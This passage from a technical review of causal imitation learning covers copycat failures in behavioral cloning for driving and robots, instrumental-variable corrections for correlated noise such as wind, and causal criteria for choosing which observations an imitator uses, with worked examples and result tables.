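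Chuang and colleagues split the network into a memory module and a policy module. The memory module sees the recent frames and learns to predict only the *change* in the expert's action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. Its features pass to the policy module, which also sees the current frame and chooses the action. Knowing that the driver was braking helps little in predicting whether she is about to stop braking, so training does little to make the memory module retain that information. The training signal from the policy module can't reach the memory module, so it can't reintroduce the shortcut there. A car that relied on the memory module alone failed every test drive.

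Chuang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 drives in dense traffic, without the speed input, and applied the frozen-frame test to three of them:

| Clone | Successful drives out of 100 | Stopped when the history was frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13 | not tested |
| Plain history | 34 | 41% |
| History with adversary | 31 | not tested |
| History with keyframe weighting | 42 | 23% |
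| History with residual action prediction | 52 | 16% |

The clones that depended less on a frozen history also drove better, which is reasonable evidence that copying was one cause of the failures. Even the best clone failed on almost half of the drives.

### Confounding or a shift in the data

Spencer and colleagues object that nothing is hidden in the brake-light example. They rely on the textbook definition of confounding, under which a state s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s). If someone set up the whole scene by hand, including the pedestrian and the brake light, the driver would act just as she does in recordings of the same scene. The two probabilities are therefore equal, so there is no confounder.

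One diagnosis is covariate shift, meaning that the clone meets a different mix of situations from the one it trained on. After a car brakes by mistake, its input shows a lit brake light and a clear road, a combination that is rare in recordings of careful drivers. The fix depends on which situations the recordings cover and what the network can represent.

If the network can represent the driver's policy, they recommend collecting more data and using a large enough network. If it can't, but the driver reached every relevant situation at least occasionally, they recommend reweighting the recordings with the help of a simulator. The clone drives in the simulator to show which situations it gets into. Each recorded frame then gets the weight

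(how often the clone is in this situation) / (how often the driver was)

Suppose frames of the car standing at a green light make up 0.1% of the recordings but 5% of the clone's driving, because the clone keeps failing to set off. Those frames in the recordings would then count fifty times as much in training. The clone retrains with the new weights, drives again, and the cycle repeats. If the recordings contain no such frames, there is nothing to reweight, and only a method such as DAgger will work.

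Under the causal diagnosis, the fix is to find and remove the inputs that don't cause the expert's actions, while Spencer and colleagues would keep the inputs and change the mix of training situations. They add that a policy often needs its past actions to move smoothly or to stick to a decision. For instance, a driver halfway through overtaking should take into account that she has already pulled out.

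Their experiments support part of this. On seven standard control tasks, plain cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the expert on nearly all of them. They also say they got reasonable results, using better optimisation and different networks, when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from cloning. But cloning left so little room for improvement on the seven tasks that the results could not show that the reweighting works.

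The driving results don't settle the question either. Keyframe weighting keeps every input and changes only the weights of the training examples, and it beat the adversarial method, as Spencer and colleagues might expect. But residual prediction, which removes information, did even better. Keyframe weighting and residual prediction also both beat DAgger, which should be the most reliable fix for covariate shift, although its 120,000 to 150,000 expert labels may have been too few compared with so many hours of recordings.

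### Robots that use too little of the past

The early clones were mostly regression policies, which output a single best guess at the action. Many recent robots instead use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. Diffusion policies can therefore represent several ways of doing a task without averaging them.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on regression and diffusion policies in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. The regression policies' actions were again more predictable from their past actions than the demonstrators' were, but the diffusion policies' actions were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the demonstrators', even though these policies received a long history.

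The remedy, past-token prediction, is also the opposite of the adversarial one. The policy has to output past actions as well as future ones, so it must extract from the history what the robot has been doing. When the robot acts, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose past actions best match those the robot actually took. Choosing among five candidates instead of taking the first added about 5% to the success rate on three hard tasks.

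These are the success rates on six simulated tasks. In the two long tasks, the robot has to remember where an object started or how many times it has already moved it:

| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, history | Diffusion, history and past-token prediction | Regression, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67% | 59% | 62% | 31% |
| Square | 79% | 17% | 89% | 78% |
| Tool hang | 51% | 0% | 75% | 40% |
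| Transport | 60% | 0% | 67% | 51% |
| Long square | 12% | 3% | 93% | 89% |
| Long ALOHA | 28% | 20% | 98% | 100% |

On four real-robot tasks, such as swapping one mug for another or delivering exactly two scoops, policies using past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without a history.

In the last column, regression policies with a history and no remedy nearly solved both long tasks, although by the same test they should have been copycats. This result deserves more attention than Torne and colleagues give it. High predictability is evidently not always harmful, and a robot that has to carry out a plan may need it.

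The result for diffusion policies may also be partly due to how Torne and colleagues trained them. To save memory, they trained the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then froze it. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *BPP* that this freezing substantially weakens a policy's use of history. When they trained the whole network together, diffusion policies with a plain history no longer failed catastrophically in simulation.

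Long chunks helped too, because a policy can't predict the next 50 actions by repeating the last one. In one task the robot had to enter a password, and the researchers tested how accurately they could read the number of buttons pressed so far from the policy's internal features. With chunks of 10 actions, the error in this count was 7.2 times as large on the robot's own runs as on the demonstrations, compared with 2.9 times for chunks of 50.

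On real robots, however, Sobol Mark and colleagues saw the old problem again. A policy with a plain history sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl when its gripper was empty, apparently replaying a demonstration. Modern policies can therefore rely on the past too much or too little, and which of these happens seems to depend more on the training recipe and the task than on whether the policy uses diffusion.

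### Choosing what to remember

Sobol Mark and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues about the cause. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and a robot that makes one mistake has a history that is missing from the demonstrations. To check whether the network was simply failing to learn what to look for, they trained it explicitly to report how many buttons it had pressed. It became more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs, its accuracy at this count fell from 86% to 18%, and its success at entering the password fell from 56% to 19%.

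Big Picture Policies (BPP) shortens the history to a few key frames. About once a second, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks whether a specified event has just happened, such as a drawer opening. The policy receives the current view and the first frame of each such event. If the robot fails three times to pick up a handful of marshmallows before it succeeds, its key frames look the same as those from a demonstration with no misses. The vision-language model takes 3 to 5 seconds to answer, so during training BPP withholds key frames from the last 3 seconds to prepare the policy for the delay.

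They compared four policies on a real two-armed robot:

| Task | Current view only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14% | 13% | 32% | 54% |

The robot's operators remembered which drawers they had opened during the demonstrations. The policy saw only the current view, so it lacked that knowledge and opened and closed the same drawer over and over. Past-token prediction helps when past movements reveal how much of the task is done, as they do with the puzzle. It fails on the drawers because the arm pulls back the same way after finding a drawer empty as after fumbling a grasp.

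With enough demonstrations of the mug task, the plain history clone caught up with BPP, as the covariate-shift account predicts. BPP needed far fewer demonstrations, but it relies on a person to write down which events matter in each task. That person supplies much of the causal knowledge that de Haan and colleagues tried to discover by trial. The vision-language model can also misjudge an event. In the marshmallow task, it sometimes counted a drop as a handful when the robot's hand was empty, and the robot then pressed the completion button too early.

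## Learning to fly from a pilot in the wind

When a driver brakes in a recording, she intended to brake, even if a car trained to imitate her learns the wrong cause for it. In other recordings, the demonstrator only partly intended the recorded action. If a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter (a small aircraft with four rotors) in a straight line on a windy day, the recording is full of swerves, because the recorded heading is the one she chose plus the push of the wind.

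Wind persists, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows that persistent noise misleads a clone however many recordings it has. Pushes that lasted only an instant would do little harm, because they would average out over enough recordings. A gust, however, moves the aircraft to the left and, while it is still blowing, also pushes the next recorded heading to the left. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes the result: an aircraft slightly to the left of its line often moves further left. A clone learns this as one of the pilot's habits, so when the real wind pushes it off course, it steers further in the same direction.

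Swamy and colleagues use "temporally correlated noise" to mean a disturbance that affects several of the expert's actions in a row. Besides wind, examples include a driver's sticking brakes and the raw material costs that affect a company's prices. The researchers suggest that such noise could also explain why some cars trained by behavioral cloning repeat their last action. This is plausible, but they don't show that the driving recordings contained such noise.

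### How much of the wind a clone copies

The following example, which is not from their paper, shows the size of the error. Let s(t) be the aircraft's distance in metres to the right of its line, and a(t) its sideways movement in one step:

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)

a(t) = −k s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1)

The pilot tries to remove a fraction k of the offset in each step. Each gust u lasts two steps, and the gusts are independent, with mean zero and variance σ².

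A clone that fits a straight line to the recordings learns the slope Cov(a, s) / Var(s). The current position already contains the gust u(t−1), which was part of the previous movement, so Cov(s(t), u(t−1)) = σ². Once the flight has settled down, the variance V of the position stays the same from step to step:

V = (1−k)² V + 2σ² + 2(1−k)σ², which gives V = 2σ²/k

The clone's slope is therefore

−k + σ²/V = −k + k/2 = −k/2

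If the pilot corrects half of the offset in each step (k = 0.5), the clone corrects only a quarter. In the same wind, the variance of the clone's position is twice the pilot's, so its typical distance from the line is about 41% greater.

Choosing the policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings would select the wrong one here. The clone's average squared error is 1.75σ², while the pilot's own rule has an error of 2σ² because it doesn't predict any of the wind. A policy that never steers also has an error of 2σ².

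### The earlier position as an instrument

Swamy and colleagues correct the error with an instrumental variable, a tool that economists have used since the 1920s to separate causes from coincidences. Their instrument is the aircraft's previous position, s(t−1). An instrument has to meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the hidden confounder. The gust u(t−1) had not started when the aircraft was at s(t−1), so the position can't depend on it.
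- It affects the action only through the current state. This holds if the pilot steers by where the aircraft is now.
- It helps to predict the current state. An aircraft that was far to the right a moment ago is probably still to the right.

Economists often have to argue at length that an instrument is independent of the confounder. Swamy points out that here the order of events provides an independent instrument without such an argument.

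With k = 0.5 and normally distributed gusts, we can collect all the moments when the aircraft was 4 metres to the right one step earlier. At those moments it is 3 metres to the right on average, and the average recorded movement is 1.5 metres to the left. Dividing 1.5 by 3 gives the pilot's true gain of 0.5, because the gusts that began since the earlier step blew left as often as right and cancel out.

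A clone instead groups the recorded moments by the aircraft's current position. When the aircraft is 3 metres to the right, the average recorded movement is only 0.75 metres to the left. A gust has often just pushed it there and is still blowing, which on average offsets half of the pilot's correction.

For a policy π of any shape, the condition to solve is

E[a(t) − π(s(t)) | s(t−1)] = 0

for every value of s(t−1). In words, the policy's errors must average zero over all the moments that share the same earlier position. Individual errors can still be large, because the policy should not predict the wind.

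### Two ways to solve the condition

DoubIL, the first of the two algorithms, applies imitation learning twice and needs a simulator. It first clones the recordings in the ordinary way. The clone is a poor guide to the pilot's intentions, but it correctly describes how the aircraft usually moved, including the effect of the wind. For each recorded position s(t−1), the program samples several movements from the clone, and the simulator computes the current positions they lead to. The program then trains a second policy so that its average action over these simulated positions matches the recorded action a(t). The gusts in the simulated positions are independent of the real gust in a(t).

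The averaging is essential, but the paper's outline of the algorithm omits it and pairs each recorded action with a single simulated position. In the example above, using a single position would give a gain of about 0.28, hardly better than the clone's 0.25, because the pilot never responded to the simulated gusts. The training loss in Swamy and colleagues' experiments does include the averaging.

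ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains two networks against each other, with the policy π making the following quantity small and an adversary f making it large:

E[2(a(t) − π(s(t))) f(s(t−1)) − f(s(t−1))²]

The adversary's best strategy is to predict the policy's average error from the earlier position. It can do this against the ordinary clone because, when the aircraft's earlier position was 4 metres to the right, the recorded movement is on average 0.75 metres further left than the clone's. The policy can remove this predictable error only by raising its gain to 0.5.

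The researchers tested both algorithms on a lunar lander and two simulated robots, the HalfCheetah and the Ant. As in the example, they added fresh noise to each of the expert's actions, plus the noise from the previous step. On the lander, both algorithms came closer than cloning did to the actions the expert had intended, especially when demonstrations were scarce. On the robots, both algorithms clearly outperformed cloning and nearly matched the expert once they had enough data.

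The researchers made the noise themselves, so these tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold. They also gave DoubIL random noise of the right shape and size, so it didn't have to learn either from the recordings.

If the earlier state is a valid instrument, the difference between the clone's action and the corrected policy's action in a given state is the average noise in that state. At 3 metres to the right, the difference is 0.75 metres. A large difference that persists with plenty of data suggests that correlated noise is present and shows where it matters most.

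Swamy and colleagues also prove a limit on the total reward the imitator loses over T steps, provided it flies in the same kind of wind as the pilot:

reward lost ≤ c × κ × ε × T²

Here ε is the remaining error in the condition, c measures how detectable a small change of action is despite the noise, and κ measures how weak the instrument is. If the earlier state determined the current one perfectly, κ would be 1. In the windy example it is 1.33. The corrected imitator no longer adds to the wind's effect, though it resists the wind no better than the pilot did.

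### When the pilot knows something too

Removing the correlation between state and action isn't always right. *What Would the Expert do(·)?* (Swamy, 2021), an earlier version of the work, discusses kinds of confounding for which cloning is the better choice. For instance, suppose the pilot keeps left because she knows of an obstacle ahead. Her position is then a real clue to what she knows, and the imitator should use it.

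Shao and colleagues deal with both kinds of hidden variable at once. In their model, the recorded action is

a(t) = π_E(s(t), o(t)) + n(t)

where π_E is the expert's policy, o(t) is what only the expert sees, and n(t) is noise that nobody sees. The imitator has the history h(t) of states and actions, and the best it can do is to average the expert's intended action over what o(t) might be:

π_h(h(t)) = E[π_E(s(t), o(t)) | h(t)]

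A clone with a memory instead learns E[a(t) | h(t)], which equals π_h(h(t)) + E[n(t) | h(t)]. The second term is nonzero because the noise persists over time, so recent states and actions carry information about its current value.

Now suppose that noise from k or more steps ago has no connection with the present noise. If we average over all recordings that share the same history up to step t−k, the noise term disappears:

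E[a(t) | h(t−k)] = E[π_h(h(t)) | h(t−k)] + E[n(t) | h(t−k)] = E[π_h(h(t)) | h(t−k)]

The policy therefore has to satisfy

E[a(t) − π_h(h(t)) | h(t−k)] = 0

so the older history serves as the instrument. It also contains clues to what the expert knew.

Their algorithm, DML-IL, solves this in two stages. It first trains a model to continue a history from step t−k to the present, then trains the policy on these generated continuations so that the real recent noise can't influence the result. DML stands for double machine learning, a statistical technique that trains the two stages on different parts of the data to keep errors in the first from distorting the second. Under standard conditions, quadrupling the number of samples halves the estimation error.

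However, a policy with memory can satisfy the condition without flying like the pilot. In the windy example with s(t−1) as the instrument, a policy could ignore the current position and always move by −0.375 times the previous position. Its errors would average zero for every previous position. The proof is useful only if the set of permitted policies excludes such solutions.

The guarantee for DML-IL is

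reward lost ≤ T² (c × ε × ν + 2δ)

where ν measures the weakness of the instrument, like κ above, and δ measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. If the permitted policies include the wrong solution, ν is infinite. More data can reduce ε but not δ, which is the part of the gap that the siren clone could never close. The limit is also loose. In an episode of 500 steps worth at most one point each, a δ of 0.001 already allows a loss of 500 points, the whole reward.

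Shao and colleagues trained their imitators on 40 expert runs of 500 steps each. In their airline simulation, only DML-IL handled both the seasonal demand and the noise from operating costs, while ResiduIL handled just the noise. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and at 20 steps the two did about equally well, because demand 20 steps ago gives little information about demand now.

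DML-IL also did best on the HalfCheetah, the Ant and a one-legged hopper, all of which had to run at a changing speed that only the expert knew. The researchers had rescaled the recorded positions so that the history would reveal this speed, but a real recording might not reveal it. Two other general methods for solving the same condition did little better than cloning on the Ant, so a correct condition isn't enough if the training is unstable.

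### How long the wind lasts

The designer has to decide how far back in time to take the instrument. If the gusts in the windy example last three steps instead of two, s(t−1) is no longer valid, because a gust that helped to put the aircraft there is still blowing. Using it anyway gives a gain of 0.34, compared with 0.16 from plain cloning. Going back two steps recovers the correct gain of 0.5.

To measure the effect of this mistake, Shao and colleagues created noise that lasted ten steps and told DML-IL that it lasted for less. A reward of 1 equals the expert's performance without noise, and 0 equals random actions:

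| Steps the method assumed (true value 10) | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

On HalfCheetah, an error of four steps did little harm, but an error of five cut the reward in half. Performance on the pricing task fell steadily as the error grew, starting with the smallest errors. A designer couldn't have known in advance which pattern to expect.

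Going back further than necessary is safe in principle, since an older state is still independent of the present noise, but it gives less information about the present state. With the two-step gusts and k = 0.5, the correlation between the current position and the one a step earlier is 0.75, and it halves with every further step. Each further step therefore requires roughly four times as many recordings to estimate the gain equally precisely. Going back ten steps instead of one requires about 260,000 times as many.

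A skilled pilot makes this problem worse. If she corrected the whole offset at every step, the aircraft's position would not depend on where it had been two steps earlier, and no amount of data would make that older position useful.

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to use the data to determine how far back the instrument should be. Their method takes a candidate instrument, such as s(t−1), and fits a policy whose errors average zero given that candidate. It then tests whether the errors are independent of the candidate, including in their spread. If the candidate is a valid instrument, the errors are just noise and should pass. If they fail, the method tries the next older state. Once it has an instrument, it learns the policy with an extended version of DoubIL or ResiduIL.

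The test can't work in every system. In the three-step example, the wrong gain of 0.34 leaves errors that are uncorrelated with s(t−1), because the gain was fitted to make them so. If the gusts are normally distributed, the errors are also independent of s(t−1), and the invalid instrument passes the test. Zeng and colleagues prove that this happens in any linear system where all the noise is normal. They also prove that if some of the noise that affects a linear system's states isn't normal, only valid instruments pass, given unlimited data. Nonlinear systems require a more technical assumption, which would be hard to check in practice.

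In simulations with noise lasting from three to seven steps, the test became more accurate as the number of demonstrations grew, eventually picking a valid instrument more than 80% of the time on the lander and about 90% on the two robots. With little data, the test may fail to detect a dependence, and because it starts with the most recent state, it will then tend to stop too soon.

The policies trained with the selected instrument beat cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL in all three environments. The comparison favoured these policies, because the noise lasted three steps and the original DoubIL and ResiduIL were designed for noise lasting two.

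Shao and colleagues say that data generally can't confirm how long the noise lasts, so they rely on the designer's knowledge of the task. Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, suggests testing older and older histories until one looks valid, much as Zeng and colleagues do. The test is worth running because a failure is informative, but the designer still needs to know something about the wind even when a history passes.

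### Noise that adds up and pilots who react late

All these methods assume that the noise is added to the expert's action. Wind comes close to this, since a gust pushes the aircraft about equally hard whatever the pilot intends. Costs in the pricing example are also additive. Additivity lets Swamy and colleagues recover the expert's policy without meeting the general conditions that other researchers derive from causal diagrams. Without it, the data usually provide only upper and lower limits on the expert's response. Shao and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for much of healthcare because it relies on additivity. The sticky brakes example may not fit the assumption either, because how much the brakes stick may depend on how hard the driver presses.

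The methods also assume that the instrument affects the action only through the current state. A human pilot takes a moment to react, so her action may respond to the aircraft's earlier position. That position then affects her action directly and is not a valid instrument, even if the wind behaves exactly as the model describes. Adding the earlier position to the policy's input would account for the delay, but the instrument would then have to come from an even earlier time, which would make it weaker.

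A real pilot can also feel the wind and may steer into it before it moves the aircraft. The same gust then both adds noise to her recorded action and influences the action she chooses. If she could report her intended action at each moment, as DAgger requires, her reports would not contain that noise. But they could still depend on a gust that she felt and the imitator can't feel.

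## Which observations to ignore: the ant, the compass and the wind

Wind can mislead an imitator by disturbing its sensors as well as by pushing it around. Tagor and colleagues simulate a four-legged robot, the Ant, that has to find its way through a maze in gusty wind. The expert, a trained program, senses which way the robot's body is facing. The imitator instead has a compass, which the wind deflects.

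The expert never uses the compass. But in the recordings, the compass reading and the expert's turns both depend on the robot's orientation, so an ordinary clone learns to steer by the compass. When the researchers changed the wind, every imitator that used the compass had a success rate of 0%.

Simply giving an imitator fewer inputs isn't safe. In the car-horn example, the imitator could make up for the missing sound only because it had all its cameras, so a designer needs a way to tell which observations to keep.

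### A compass that works until the wind changes

A simplified version, which is not from their paper, shows how badly the compass can mislead. The Ant stands at a junction, facing left or right with equal probability, and the correct move is to go the way it faces. The expert knows its orientation and always moves correctly. The compass shows the true orientation in calm air and the opposite one when the wind blows. These are the shares of correct moves:

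| | Wind 10% of the time (as in the recordings) | Wind 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 100% |
| Clone that follows the compass | 90% | 10% |
| Clone that ignores the compass | 50% | 50% |

The compass clone would win by 90% to 50% on held-out recordings made in the same wind, and more such recordings would not change the result. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes similar risks when a hospital adopts a policy from another hospital whose devices are calibrated differently, or when a car gets a new camera system.

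Ignoring the compass also has a drawback, because the clone without it can only guess. That clone does better than the one with the compass only if the wind blows more than half the time, so a designer who expects calm weather should keep the compass.

In this version the compass does no harm until the wind changes. Tagor and colleagues give an example in which it does harm even in the original conditions, because the wind also affects the outcome. Two routes lead to the goal. The sheltered route succeeds three quarters of the time in any weather, while the exposed route always succeeds in calm air and never in wind. During the recordings the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the two routes succeed equally often. The expert can't sense the wind and takes whichever route it is facing. It faces the sheltered route two thirds of the time. The compass points to the route the expert is facing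 in calm air and to the other route in wind.

| Policy | Success, wind 25% of the time (as in the recordings) | Success, wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Sheltered route at random, two thirds of the time | 75% | 58% |
| Follow the compass | 69% | 40% |
| Always the sheltered route | 75% | 75% |

In the recordings, the air was calm whenever the compass pointed to the exposed route and the expert took it, because the compass and the orientation agree only in calm air. The clone takes the exposed route every time the compass points there, but the wind is blowing in 40% of those cases. An imitator that ignores the compass and copies only how often the expert took each route does exactly as well as the expert in any wind.

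Reweighting the recordings doesn't help here, although Spencer and colleagues recommend it for some kinds of covariate shift. Tagor and colleagues prove that the clone still follows the compass, because changing how much weight a reading gets doesn't change the expert's most common move for that reading.

### When a hidden reason does not matter

Suppose the driver in the siren example had braked at a hundred corners because of a song on the radio. Her reason would still be missing from the video, but a clone that braked at a random tenth of corners would drive as well as she did, because the song is unrelated to the danger at the junction. A hidden reason matters only if it is connected to the outcome other than through the action.

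Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turn this idea into a test that needs only a causal diagram. They call the expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy that gives the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's in every world that fits the diagram. The recordings need not include the outcome.

The test starts by erasing the arrows that lead out of the action X. The designer then looks for a set Z of the imitator's inputs that blocks every remaining path between X and the outcome Y:

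(X ⊥ Y | Z) in the diagram without the arrows out of X

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", and Z can't include anything that the action influences. This condition is the policy backdoor criterion. If a set passes, the imitator should clone the expert from those inputs alone:

π(x | z) = P(x | z)

Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If no set of observations meets it, no policy can be guaranteed to match the expert from the diagram and the recordings alone.

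Most variables block a path when they are in Z. A collider, which is a variable where two arrows on the path meet, does the opposite. It blocks the path when the designer leaves it out, and including it opens the path. The compass is a collider:

route ← orientation → compass ← wind → success

Orientation and wind are independent, so we can't infer anything about the wind from the expert's choice of route unless we also know the compass reading. If the compass points to the exposed route and the expert takes it, the air must be calm. Using the compass therefore connects the expert's choice to the wind, and through the wind to success.

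### Two driving diagrams

Zhang and colleagues apply the criterion to drone footage of highway traffic. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights, which drivers also watch.

In their imitable diagram, a driver adjusts her speed to the car ahead and its tail light. A car to her left also reacts to the tail light, and to the weather. The weather, which is missing from the data, affects how well the drive goes, but the tail light affects it only through the driver's speed. The path to check is

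driver's speed ← tail light → left car brakes ← weather → outcome

The left car's braking is a collider, so the imitator should ignore it and use only the speed of the car ahead. In a simulation based on highway data, the distribution of outcomes for a clone that did this differed from the driver's by 0.0018, on a measure that is zero when the two distributions are identical. The difference was 0.2937 for a clone that also used the left car's braking.

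Now suppose the tail light affects the outcome directly, for instance because it shows that the car ahead is about to stop. This adds another path:

driver's speed ← tail light → outcome

Only the tail light could block this path, and the film doesn't show it, so no choice of inputs passes. In a simple version by Zhang and colleagues, the tail light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the film shows, and the driver's action is right only if it suits the tail light. The driver always scores 1, while the clone averages 0.5 however many recordings it learns from.

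A designer can know that imitation will succeed without being able to calculate the result. In the imitable diagram, the designer can't work out the driver's rule from the film, because the rule depends on the tail light, and can't calculate the imitator's score, because nobody recorded the outcomes. The designer knows only that the imitator's score will equal the driver's. Conversely, in another of their examples, a designer can calculate how any policy would score, but imitation fails because every policy scores 0.5 while the expert scores 1.

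Imitation may still succeed when a diagram fails the test, if the actual probabilities allow it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the expert has hidden information and succeeds 82% of the time, but so does an imitator that always takes the same action. Their algorithm searches for such policies. If the outcome is missing from the recordings, the algorithm needs a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome.

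*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) uses the knowledge that some arrows apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a driver may ignore the tail light of a car far ahead. Its method checks a separate diagram for each circumstance. It also proves that deciding imitability with such knowledge is NP-hard, so the calculation may be impractical for large diagrams.

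### Repairing an early guess

An imitator that takes several actions can sometimes correct an early mistake. Suppose a driver hears on the radio that one of two lanes is closed ahead, and she moves to the open lane at once. An imitator without a radio has to guess. Later, a sign shows which lane is open. In the recordings, the driver is already in the open lane by then and stays there, so a clone that uses its current lane as an input may learn to stay in its lane even if it guessed wrong. A clone that uses only the sign moves to the open lane whatever it guessed earlier.

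This story is based on one of the diagrams that Kumor and colleagues use to extend the criterion to several actions. The designer starts with the last action and works backwards, checking each action on a diagram in which the imitator already takes the later ones. An action passes if its inputs block every path to the outcome, as before, or if it no longer influences the outcome once the imitator has taken its later actions. The early lane choice passes the second way, but only if the later choice uses the sign alone. Kumor and colleagues prove that this sequential criterion is also necessary and sufficient, and give an efficient algorithm for finding the inputs.

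They tested it on four small diagrams, generating 10,000 random worlds for each. In a diagram where a later action could repair an earlier one, the average score of a clone with the right inputs differed from the expert's by 0.04%, about the size of the sampling error. With all the available inputs, the difference was 0.26%. In a diagram that failed the criterion, the difference was still only 0.19%.

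The wrong inputs therefore do very little harm in a typical random world. The large failures, such as 0.5 against 1, come from examples in which the outcome depends entirely on the missing fact. The criterion shows where such a failure is possible, but not how likely or how large it is.

### What the recordings can still guarantee

When no set of inputs passes, the recordings still limit how badly an action can turn out. Suppose that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, that the expert takes action x in state s with probability P(x | s), and that the average outcome when she does so is r(s, x). We want R(s, x), the average outcome if someone took x every time in state s. The recordings supply the result for the cases in which the expert chose x. In the other cases, the result could be anything from 0 to 1. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore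 use these bounds:

r(s, x) P(x | s) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ r(s, x) P(x | s) + 1 − P(x | s)

This approach, which works with a range because the data can't determine a single value, is called partial identification.

In the siren example, suppose the right action scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. The driver brakes at 10% of corners and is always right. The recordings alone show only that always braking would score between 0.1 and 1, and never braking between 0.9 and 1. The true scores are 0.1 and 0.9, the lowest that the recordings allow. An imitator that never brakes is therefore guaranteed at least 0.9, but the driver scores 1. This scoring treats hitting an ambulance as no worse than braking unnecessarily.

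Ruan and colleagues prove that if hidden variables may affect the expert's actions, the rewards and the next states, no policy can guarantee the expert's performance. For every policy, there is some environment that fits the recordings in which the imitator does worse than the expert.

They offer methods for two easier cases, both based on GAIL, which rewards an imitator for behaving indistinguishably from the expert. If the hidden variables affect only the actions and rewards, the method gives less weight to actions the expert rarely took, because the recordings contain less evidence about them. If they affect only the actions and next states, the imitator trains in the least favourable environment that fits the recordings. Neither method needs recorded rewards, but the designer has to specify a family of reward functions that contains the right one.

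Each method has a guarantee that applies only if the trained imitator matches the expert even in the worst case. When rewards are uncertain, the imitator can't do this in a one-step problem like the siren. Over many steps, it may be able to make up the difference by reaching better situations than the expert did. In a driving simulation with hidden conditions such as slippery roads, Ruan and colleagues' method for uncertain rewards earned more reward than cloning or ordinary GAIL.

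### Through the maze without a compass

The sequential criterion is hard to apply to the Ant, whose runs last up to 1,000 steps. The full diagram has thousands of variables, and the set of inputs grows with every step. The calculation took Tagor and colleagues more than four hours for a diagram of 2,000 steps.

They shorten it by assuming that hidden influences reach back at most k steps and that the causal structure stays the same throughout the run. They can then solve a diagram of k + 1 steps in a few seconds and reuse the answer at every step. They chose k = 10 for the Ant and k = 2 for a simulated humanoid, which can't sense its own velocity and has a vibration sensor that earth tremors disturb.

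Choosing the right inputs doesn't stop small errors from building up. Causal cloning, which is ordinary cloning with only the approved inputs, reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where a successful run takes the Ant about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a large maze, which takes about 700. In a humanoid maze that takes more than 1,000 steps, it reached 30.8%. The humanoid has a different body and a different hidden disturbance, so maze length may not explain the whole drop.

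The researchers therefore adapted two existing methods that let the imitator practise, naming the new versions Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn. Both learn a value for each action that takes its later consequences into account. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 to every step in the expert's recordings and 0 to every step the imitator takes. The imitator learns to prefer actions that lead back to situations the expert reached, which helps it recover when it drifts off course. Causal IQ-Learn learns values that make the expert's steps look more rewarding than the imitator's, rather than using fixed rewards.

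These are the success rates after the hidden disturbance changed. The last column gives the best result among ordinary cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn, all of which used the compass or the vibration sensor:

| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best with the disturbed sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0% |
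| Ant, large | 55.9% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 10.4% | 0% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Across the four mazes pooled, the two new methods succeeded about 90% as often as the expert, but on single mazes this ranged from 43% to 114%. The imitators had only 100 test runs each in the large humanoid maze, so the small differences there mean little. An imitator can beat the expert because the expert can't sense the wind or the tremors either.

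When the wind was the same as in the recordings, the imitators with the compass did about as well as those without it, and sometimes better.

The advantage of ignoring the compass also depends on how far the wind deflects it. At 15% of the full deflection, GAIL succeeded in 80.5% of runs in the medium maze with the compass and 76.6% without it. In the large maze, still at 15%, the best method with the compass succeeded in 21.2% of runs, compared with 51.8% for Causal SQIL. At 50% deflection, ordinary SQIL and IQ-Learn failed completely in both mazes.

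### Where the results may not carry over

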